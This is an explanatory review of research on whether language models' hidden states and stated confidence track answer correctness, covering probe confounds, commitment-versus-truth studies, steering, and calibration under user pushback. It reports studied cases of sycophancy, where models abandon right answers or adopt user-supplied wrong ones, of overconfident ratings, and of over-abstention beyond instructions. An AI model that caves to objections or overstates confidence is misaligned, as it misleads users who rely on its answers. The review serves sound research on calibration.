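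Bulut measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct. For 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to 91,573 mathematics problems, Bulut predicted whether each attempt succeeded from the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt. This predictor uses no information from the attempt it is scoring, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in published studies of probes. On 64 difficult science questions, with 256 attempts each by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUROC was 0.917. The predictor can't be used on new questions because it needs graded attempts, but its results mean that an AUROC of 0.87 across questions does not show that a probe detects anything beyond difficulty.

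### Comparing answers to the same question

An earlier study reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that read only the first four tokens of a trace. Bulut rebuilt that experiment using public data containing 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at each of 128 MATH problems. With attempts from different problems mixed together, the probe reached 0.849. Bulut then compared attempts within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The probe's average AUROC was now 0.496, and it stayed close to chance (0.5) at all ten points tested, up to token 512.

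Even the mixed figure fell to about 0.55 by token 32. Bulut's explanation is that the first hidden states still reflect the problem statement, and that this influence fades as the model writes. The hidden states did contain some information about the attempt itself. A probe trained only on differences within problems reached 0.556 at best. In three problems where failures were rare, separate probes detected them from the fourth token with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with little reasoning.

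Bulut predicts that the same controls would substantially shrink Zhang and colleagues' results, but did not test this. The two probes also read hidden states at different points. Zhang and colleagues read the state just after an answer, when there is something to check. Their segments for this 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 700 tokens on MATH, so most of Bulut's readings probably came before the model's first answer.

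In at least one task, a model demonstrably checks its current answer. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries combinations and marks each as a failure until it finds that 40 × 14 / 20 works. Linear probes on the model's hidden states just before it wrote its verdict separated successes from failures with over 90% accuracy in most layers. The puzzle's difficulty can't explain this, because the model fails several times on the same puzzle before it succeeds.

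Lee and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism to certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. These heads attended to the target number in the prompt, and switching off as few as three of them stopped the model from recognising a solution. The researchers found similar components in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. But this check only requires comparing a result with a number in the prompt, and few real problems include the answer.

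Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* looks for a signal before any answer appears. The main model has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Each question gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In earlier versions of the study, the probe read everything before the final-answer line, but an audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. In the revised test, the probe read only the first 48 tokens, and Kirin left out answers that already contained a conclusion.

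The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, a form of sequence likelihood. Only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, so both figures are rough. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and built a stronger baseline by combining token confidence with six facts about each question, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps.

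| | AUROC across questions | Right answer scores higher, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both together | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the baseline did as well as the hidden states, and adding the hidden states to it produced a gain whose confidence interval just included zero. Within questions, the hidden states did clearly better. The 74% comes from only 73 pairs, with an interval of 64% to 83%. In a larger set of 237 pairs that included those 73, the figure was 71%.

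Within a question, the probe may be detecting how early an answer states its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe favoured the right answer in 76% of these pairs but in only 52% of the others. The information is also available in the text. A simple word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens favoured the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, and a fine-tuned language model did so in 72%. The probe scored 53% on school arithmetic and 57% on another version of the looped model, and neither result is distinguishable from chance.

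Text features also account for most of a probe's performance on complete traces. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracked and the length of its sentences, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Both differences are smaller than 0.05, the minimum gain the researchers had decided beforehand to count as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

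They also restarted the model from many points along its failed traces to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some failures, it could have recovered from every point tested. In others, it could no longer recover after a single wrong step, and in the rest it had almost no chance from the start. At 8 billion parameters, the probe missed 47% of the recoverable failures, meaning it gave them a score of at least 0.5. It missed 81% of the failures caused by a single step, and its miss rate for the problems with almost no chance from the start was within two percentage points of that.

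A probe that read only difficulty would give its lowest scores to the hopeless problems, so this one must respond to something besides difficulty. That signal is least useful where the model is furthest from a solution. Another probe read the same hidden states but was trained partly on the model's chances of recovering, and it tended to score the single-step failures below the recoverable ones. How a probe ranks failures therefore depends on its training as well as on the model.

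### How much the question gives away

When a probe reads the hidden state before the model writes anything, there is no written answer to evaluate. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes of this kind on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. The signal was strongest in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, but the probes did not generalize well to mathematical reasoning.

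Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applied similar probes to mathematics and programming and found that the difficulty recovered by the probes differs systematically from human ratings and changes with the way the model samples its answers. A developer can use such a probe to send each question to the model most likely to solve it, without judging any particular answer.

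*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much hidden states improve predictions over a baseline that uses features of the prompt and the category of the question. For predicting correctness, they added about three percentage points or less, and within a single category the gain was indistinguishable from zero. They helped more in predicting whether a model would refuse or invent an answer, beating a classifier based on word frequencies by 7.4 points. The model's internal computation has to produce a refusal, whereas the correctness of an answer also depends on facts about the outside world that the model need not represent.

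### Errors that resemble knowledge

A model may give a wrong answer because it has learned nothing about the subject, or because it has learned something that doesn't fit the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with birthplaces. A model whose training data often mentions Barack Obama near "Chicago" may say that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. It may also say that an obscure person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, without having learned any link between her and that city.

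To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 of 12,293 factual prompts correctly. Of its errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The table shows how well five readings separated each kind of error from correct answers.

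| Reading | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views measure only the popularity of the question's subject, but they separate unassociated errors from correct answers nearly as well as the probes do. The models mostly fail on obscure subjects, so a probe that detects whether the subject is familiar will seem to detect false answers. It then does poorly on associated errors, which concern well-known subjects. Associated errors made up 14% of the answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, so they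 may encounter these errors more than the overall counts suggest.

This result follows partly from how the errors were defined. Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors because they depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do, so a probe on attention to the name was bound to perform poorly. The other probes are a fairer test, and the best of them still reached 0.69, so there may be a weak signal of truth. The researchers also trained the model to decline questions on which it had made errors. It declined 82% of new unassociated errors after training on that type, but only 33% of new associated errors after training on those.

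### Does a model have special access to its own correctness?

If hidden states held private information about correctness, a model should predict its own successes better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this on larger models by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which questions each of them would answer correctly in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. When the predictors saw only the question, neither model predicted its own successes better than the other model did. In one comparison, their accuracies were 77.6% and 78.2%.

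Accuracy is a crude measure here because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. Always predicting success would do about as well as these predictors, and two predictors that had learned very little would also tie. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model on these exams, so knowing the subject seems to matter more than having written the answer.

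Xiao and colleagues then trained one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models. It predicted whether Llama3-70B was right with an AUROC of 0.849, against 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). That comparison favours the trained predictor, since Llama's P(True) had no such training. A fairer comparison is with a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own graded answers. That version predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.835, against 0.867 for the version trained on all eight models.

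These predictors used more than the question's difficulty. The shared predictor was 7 percentage points more accurate when it was also given the option a model had chosen than when it was given only the question. This gain must come from assessing the answer, which an outside model can also do.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that tests like this can miss private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their three models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so one model's hidden states can predict another's results well even if each model also has private information. They therefore looked separately at questions where one model was right and another wrong.

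The 5% advantage they found there for factual questions is a share of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. The raw difference is small, mostly between 0.015 and 0.035. It appears from the early-to-middle layers onward and tends to grow with depth, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact. In a follow-up with the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage was 0.022 and 0.015 on two sets of factual questions, with none on a third and again none on mathematics. Since the probes saw only the question, the private information is about whether the model can recall the fact, not whether a particular answer is right.

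### Right answers and answers the model endorses

Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but a probe may still track something other than correctness, such as the model's own opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two. Lu sampled eight answers to each question in two sets, one on mathematics and one on film actors, and kept one right and one wrong answer per question. The model then judged whether each answer was correct, and Lu kept the questions on which both judgments were clear. Right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses help show whether a probe tracks correctness or the model's opinion.

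Lu used only the correctness labels to compute the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers. Every question contributed one right and one wrong answer, so differences in difficulty cancel. If the resulting direction tracks correctness, scoring new answers along it should rank the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones. When Lu took the direction from one set of questions and applied it to the other, the endorsed wrong answers ranked higher in all eight comparisons, across four models with up to 14 billion parameters.

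Lu chose these cases because correctness and the model's opinion conflict in them, so they don't show how often a probe would mislead in ordinary use. The two usually agree, and then a probe that tracks the model's opinion is also right. But it will fail when the model is confidently wrong, which is when a user most needs a warning. Probes must detect more than opinion, because the probe of Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question better than P(True) did. They trained and tested it on the same kinds of factual question, whereas Lu moved between mathematics and films. Perhaps only the part of the signal that tracks the model's opinion carries over from one subject to another.

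## Does stated confidence report correctness or readiness to stand by an answer?

Lu's experiment concerned hidden states, but the same doubt applies to the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. That number is meant to be the chance that the current answer is correct. It might instead reflect how ready the model is to stand by that answer.

Models are less likely to change an answer when they can see that they gave it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B for the latitudes of cities, with two options each. A second prompt gave advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final answer. It either showed Gemma's first answer or had "xx" in its place. Seeing the first answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, but it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when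 the answer was shown and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden, averaged over several kinds of advice. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. These results concern the model's choices and don't show that seeing its first answer affects its stated confidence.

### Rate the answer, then commit or abstain

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested stated confidence with a two-stage task. In the first stage, a model answers a question, and a separate prompt asks how likely that answer is to be correct. The model picks one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or gives a number from 0 to 100. In the second stage, a new prompt shows the question and answer again, and the model either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains. The model gives its rating before it is told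 about this choice.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B did the task without reasoning first. Kumaran used hard factual questions from SimpleQA, with four options each, and exam questions from MMLU-Pro, with ten options each. For comparison, Kumaran recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, after flattening the probabilities to improve calibration, by an amount fitted on other questions.

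Each score has one AUROC for correctness and another for the decision. The second is the chance that an answer the model later commits to scores higher than one it withholds. Kumaran calls the difference the decision-truth gap:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The table gives both AUROCs on SimpleQA, using the ten phrases for stated confidence.

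| | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: decision | Option probability: correctness | Option probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across both datasets, the AUROC for correctness was 0.53 to 0.65 for the phrases, 0.51 to 0.68 for the numbers, and 0.62 to 0.80 for the option probabilities. The range for the numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where it answered 100 almost every time. The gap for the phrases was positive in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.13. The median gap for the option probabilities was 0.02, and only Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA had a gap above 0.05.

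The standard second-stage prompt included a warning to be careful because some questions had no correct option. Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for stated confidence remained. Abstention was somewhat related to correctness, since every model abstained 3 to 22 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

### A simple cut-off also produces a gap

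Suppose a model gives six answers and commits whenever its confidence is at least 0.7.

| Confidence | Correct | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | Commit |
| 0.90 | No | Commit |
| 0.85 | Yes | Commit |
| 0.60 | No | Abstain |
| 0.50 | Yes | Abstain |
| 0.40 | No | Abstain |

Confidence separates the two decisions perfectly, so its AUROC for the decision is 1. The right answer has higher confidence in six of the nine right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.67 and the gap is 0.33. This gap doesn't require a separate readiness to commit. The confidence could be a noisy estimate of correctness that predicts the decision better because the model uses it to decide.

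Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it by removing the evidence from stated confidence. The option probability serves as the measure of evidence, because it was the best predictor of correctness. For each model and dataset, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from the option probability:

$$\text{stated confidence} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{option probability} + \varepsilon$$

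The residual ε is the stated confidence minus the value the line predicts. If the line predicts 0.8 for two answers and their stated confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, the residuals are 0.1 and −0.1.

For the ten phrases, the residual predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. The size of the effect varied a lot. On SimpleQA, the residual kept about 90% of the phrases' above-chance power to predict Gemma 4's decisions, but only 17% of their power to predict GPT-4o's. In the reverse analysis, Kumaran removed stated confidence from the option probability, and the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

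Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a component tied to commitment and unrelated to truth. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be pure noise and would predict neither correctness nor commitment. That holds only if the noise enters when the model writes its rating. If the model overestimates an answer's chance of being correct and then acts on that estimate, the same error raises both the rating and the chance of committing. With a cut-off at 0.8, the model in the example would commit to the answer it rated 0.9 and withhold the one it rated 0.7, so the residuals would predict its decisions perfectly without containing any information about truth.

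The analysis therefore shows that something besides the measured evidence moves the rating and the decision together. It can't show whether this is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness. Kumaran accepts that stated confidence may still be a subjective estimate of correctness. The distinction hardly matters to a user, since either can produce a high rating for a wrong answer.

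The design also gives stated confidence an advantage in predicting the decision. The model rereads its answer before giving either the rating or the decision, while the option probability is measured when it first answers. P(True) would have been a useful comparison because it is a token probability that is also measured after rereading. If P(True) showed the same gap, the cause would be rereading rather than stating a number.

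### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the task with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning turned on. Two harder datasets brought the number of combinations to 16. The models saw their reasoning again when they rated the answer and when they decided. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

The residual analysis is much weaker here because the option probability is no longer a good measure of evidence. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, it has usually settled on one option, and the probabilities reflect little of its earlier uncertainty. Option probabilities were available in only seven combinations, and in four of those stated confidence was the better predictor of correctness. For Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, the AUROCs were 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for the option probability.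 Stated confidence still predicted the decision after Kumaran controlled for the option probability and correctness, but controlling for such a poor measure of evidence leaves much of the effect of evidence in place.

### A judgment formed just after the answer

Experiments on the models' internals help explain why the rating and the decision agree. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied where the rating comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The model might compute its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might form a judgment as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve that judgment later. The researchers focused on the line break right after the answer. A language model reads from left to right, so a later request for a rating can't affect its processing at that point.

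Copying the hidden state at this line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer in the text were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Both swaps had larger effects than swaps between questions with similar ratings. With a short rating prompt, blocking the model's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model was therefore mostly using a judgment it had already stored.

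That judgment reflects more than the probability of the answer's words. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. The researchers interpreted this hidden state as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

In the two-stage study, Kumaran found that the model's internal state just after the answer also predicts the later decision. A probe on Gemma 4 predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would commit, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. On the last word of the question, before the model had read the options, the AUROCs were only 0.68 for commitment and 0.53 for correctness.

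The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising given that the model itself produces the decision. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* similarly found that hidden states predicted refusals well, and the model produces those too.

Kumaran tested for a causal effect by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. The direction was the average difference in hidden states between answers with high and low stated confidence, minus the part it shared with the corresponding direction for option probability. Pushing Gemma 4 toward low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already abstained on only 15% of questions. Steering with a direction specific to option probability also changed the model's decisions, so stated confidence reflects one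 of several influences on commitment.

An earlier paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), found that Gemma 3 27B abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when pushed most strongly toward high confidence. But the researchers built the direction from the margin between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for the option to abstain. The direction therefore included the inclination to abstain, so some effect on abstention was to be expected.

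As the share of questions the model answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers must have been right about half the time, so many of the answers the model had withheld were nearly as good as those it gave.

The same study shows that readiness to answer depends on more than confidence. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only above a certain confidence, it was much more cautious than instructed. With a calibrated confidence of 80%, it abstained half the time even when the required level was only about 46%.

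The study also reports that GPT-4o's option probabilities predict correctness on SimpleQA with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.74 in the two-stage study, although the model's accuracy was 63.7% in both. The discrepancy matters because the residual analysis uses those probabilities as its measure of evidence.

### Poor ratings without an answer to defend

Miao and Ungar (2026), who work outside Kumaran's company, Google DeepMind, studied how smaller models represent accuracy and stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5 7B, both probes predicted fairly well, but the cosine similarity between their directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

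Two probes can point in different directions and still rely on related information, so Miao and Ungar ran a stricter test. After they removed from the hidden states the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. So the model had information about its chances of success that its ratings barely reflected.

Their prompt asked the model how confident it was that it could solve a problem, and told it not to solve it. The ratings therefore describe the question rather than a current answer, which limits what they show about attachment to an answer. But the ratings were poor even though the models had no answer to stand by, which suggests that attachment doesn't fully explain poor ratings.

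Miao and Ungar report that the problem gets worse when a model rates its confidence and solves the task in one reply. The directions for high confidence and high accuracy went from weakly aligned (0.26 at one layer) to opposed (−0.63 at another). They attribute this to interference from reasoning. However, their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the model had written no reasoning when it gave the rating.

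### Stopping, or going back over an answer

Each time a reasoning model proposes an answer in a trace, it faces a similar choice between stopping and continuing. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) asked three 32-billion-parameter models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer. They used these ratings to extract a direction for high confidence.

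Steering along the confidence direction changed the probability that the model would recheck its work about as much as steering along a direction derived directly from whether the model stopped or continued. Steering toward high confidence from the middle of a trace onward made the models propose 4.18 fewer answers on average and write about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little change in accuracy. Steering toward low confidence made them propose 4.75 more answers and write about 2,500 more tokens.

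This result concerns rechecking an answer more than changing it, because in 84% to 89% of traces the model proposed the same answer several times and no other. It also shows a difference between the model's internal state and its stated confidence. Stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.15 with stopping, although the highest possible value was 0.59 because most proposals were not final. On traces with wrong answers, stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with stopping in two of the models, but the position of their hidden states along the confidence direction was still correlated with it (0.36 and 0.58). In the third model, that position was unrelated to stopping.

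Cheng and colleagues also found traces in which the model gave up and wrote that it had spent so much time that it would go with its current answer. A model can therefore commit to an answer without being confident in it.

### What remains of correctness, and what training can add

Stated confidence still helps predict whether an answer is correct. In the trivia experiments of Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.71, close to the 0.75 for the answer's average token probability. The values were lower in the two-stage study partly because many of the models' wrong answers were nearly as plausible as the right ones. The wrong options on SimpleQA included one written to resemble the correct answer, and the models chose it in 76% to 84% of their errors. That study's models are also older or smaller than today's best, and Igoe and colleagues found better discrimination in two frontier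 models, though on a different task.

A rating can still be useful when there is a decision-truth gap. If a model's ratings had an AUROC of 0.85 for correctness and 0.95 for its decisions, they would be informative about correctness as well as closely tied to commitment. The AUROC for correctness is the one that matters to a user. A developer who sees that a model withholds its low-rated answers would still need to check the ratings against known answers to find out whether they track truth.

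Where such answers exist, developers can also use them to improve the ratings. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each rating up or down. This reduced the ECE on mathematics problems from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The steered rating is essentially the probe's estimate in words, so the improvement depends on how good the probe is.

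Training could instead make the rating reflect correctness. Miao and Ungar cite ConfTuner, which fine-tunes models with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability matches the answer's chance of being right. Under one such rule, the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 if the model states 0.6 and 0.33 if it states 0.9.

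The rule also rewards separating answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. Stating 0.6 for all of them still gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 0.9 and 0.3 lowers it to 0.15. The penalty depends on whether an answer is correct, not on whether the model would stand by it, so the rule penalises confidence that comes from attachment alone. The model can lower the penalty only to the extent that it can tell the two groups apart.

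## Does confidence still follow correctness after the user disagrees?

Every clue in the city game was true and helpful. Real users also object to answers, sometimes wrongly, and models often give in. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to side with a user at the expense of accuracy. A model that switches from a right answer to a wrong one does less harm if its confidence also falls, because the system can then warn the user or ask for help.

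### What an objection should do to confidence

An objection can be evidence. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After an objection, Bayes' rule gives the answer a probability of

$$\frac{0.6\times0.2}{0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.6}=\frac{0.12}{0.36}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

A model that becomes less sure of this answer is reasoning well. But if users object to right and wrong answers equally often, the probability should stay at 0.6. In most of the experiments below, the researchers object whether or not the answer is right, so a bare objection gives no information about correctness, though the model has no way of knowing this.

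Switching to another answer doesn't justify high confidence in it either. In the example, all the alternatives together have a probability of 2/3. If several are plausible, each is much less likely than that. A model could therefore switch answers far too easily when the user disagrees and still be well calibrated, provided it had low confidence in the answers it switched to.

### Calibration after one pushback

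*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, by Zhang and colleagues (not the city-game team), tested whether this happens. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions from three datasets, then replied to each answer with one of eight critical messages chosen at random. The messages ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to an insult, and only one proposed a different answer. They measured calibration with ECE@T, the ECE of the answers given at turn T. With sequence likelihood as the confidence score, one critical message raised ECE by about 20 percentage points on TriviaQA, 14 on SciQ and 10 on Natural Questions. Many more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the likelihoods didn't fall to match, so the model became overconfident.

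Among conversations in which likelihood rose after the user pushed back, an average of 23.7% had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so confidence can rise even when the answer gets worse. To tell whether a rise makes such a switch more likely, we would also need the percentage for conversations in which likelihood fell.

The other readings became less calibrated too. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, in percentage points:

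| Score | ECE@1 | ECE@2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Self-consistency | 19.8 | 28.1 |
| Verbalized confidence | 22.0 | 41.7 |
| P(True) | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| Trained probe, one target for all turns | 6.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained probe, separate targets for each turn (MTCal) | 5.0 | 2.3 |

The error rose by about 10 points for Llama and Qwen2.5 7B but only 3 for Gemma 2 9B. These figures are averages over the untrained scores, the simple rescaling method and the one-target probe on all three datasets.

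Much of Llama's problem came from computing each answer's likelihood given the conversation so far. Zhang and colleagues also scored each later answer as if it were a direct reply to the original question, with the pushback and earlier answers removed. Llama's error then stayed between 7 and 10 points for five turns. Given only the question, the model must have assigned fairly low probabilities to many of the answers it had adopted under pressure. The change helped Qwen less, and its error stayed above 20 points.

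### What the trained probe learns

MTCal is a small two-layer network that takes the language model's last-layer hidden states, averaged over the input tokens. The language model stays unchanged. To train the network, Zhang and colleagues sort the answers at each turn into bins by sequence likelihood and compute the accuracy in each bin. Each answer's training target is its bin's accuracy rather than a label of right or wrong. The training loss averages the squared differences between target and prediction, first over the turns of each conversation and then over conversations.

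Suppose second-turn answers with likelihoods between 0.8 and 0.9 are right 45% of the time. The network learns to output 0.45 for all of them. First-turn answers with the same likelihoods might be right 85% of the time, so their target would be 0.85. The ablation in the table pools the turns when computing targets, which raises the error at turn 2 from 2.3 points to 21.3.

The design also means that the low error doesn't show that MTCal can tell right answers from wrong ones. A right and a wrong answer in the same bin have the same target, so training doesn't reward the network for separating them. A lookup table that took only the turn number and the likelihood could match every target exactly. The Brier score does reward separating right from wrong, but over all turns on TriviaQA it improved only from 0.222 for likelihood to 0.200 for MTCal. Zhang and colleagues report no AUROC. MTCal clearly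 corrects the overconfidence that follows pushback, but the evidence that it identifies wrong answers is much weaker.

They also found that a network trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on the other two datasets. However, training and testing used the same eight pushback messages, so they did not test whether the correction still works on a new kind of objection.

In a longer example from the study, the model is asked for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. It correctly answers Henry IV and repeats this after each of two objections, while its MTCal score rises from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75. When it switches to Henry of Grosmont, the score drops to 0.44. Keeping an answer despite objections is a reasonable sign that it is correct if the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. But each dialogue in the study ended as soon as the model changed its answer, so in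 every turn before the last, it was still giving its original answer.

### An objection and a proposed answer do different things

A message such as "No, it was Henry of Grosmont" both rejects the model's answer and supplies another. Tran separated these two parts. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then continued each conversation with different second messages.

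| Second message | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 4 | 12 |
| The same, but change only if sure of an error | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement with the model's answer | 2 | 8 |
| Objection without another answer | 12 | 71 |
| Correct answer, stated plainly | 57 | 10 |
| Objection with the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong answer, stated plainly | 1 | 77 |
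| Objection with a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the "losses" after a message with the correct answer are mistakes by the automatic answer matcher.)

The answer the user supplies determines which answer the model switches to. When the user stated the correct answer without any criticism, the model corrected 57 errors, nearly as many as when the user also objected. The same contrast between supplying an answer and only objecting appeared across seven models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Tran also found it with 27 everyday rewordings. The model went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 30% of conversations when the user said "I think it's" followed by the correct answer, but in under 5% when the user said "I think you might be off". Both percentages are of all conversations, including those where the first answer was already right.

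Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer string in the user's message, not the act of objecting. This holds up well for corrections of wrong answers but is too strong for answers that were already right. An objection that named no alternative, and so gave the model nothing better to move to, still made it abandon 71 of the 119 right answers, almost as many as a wrong answer stated on its own did.

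Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found independent support while checking SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy. SycEval compares objections made before and after the model answers, but at its two weakest levels of pressure, only the earlier objection names an answer. When Gupta and colleagues changed the later objection to name one too, the share of replies that matched the user's answer rose by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and setting. Some rise was inevitable, since a model can match an unnamed answer only by coincidence. But the effect nearly disappeared at the levels where both objections already named an answer, which suggests that naming the answer caused it.

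Surprisingly, a plainly stated wrong answer did more damage in Tran's table than the same answer with an objection. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found something similar in models that process images as well as text. When the pressure came in a single message, a bare statement of the wrong answer swayed the models in 58% of cases on average, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority and 40% for a claim that others agreed. Perhaps models treat a plain statement as information and an objection as an opinion, but neither experiment tests this.

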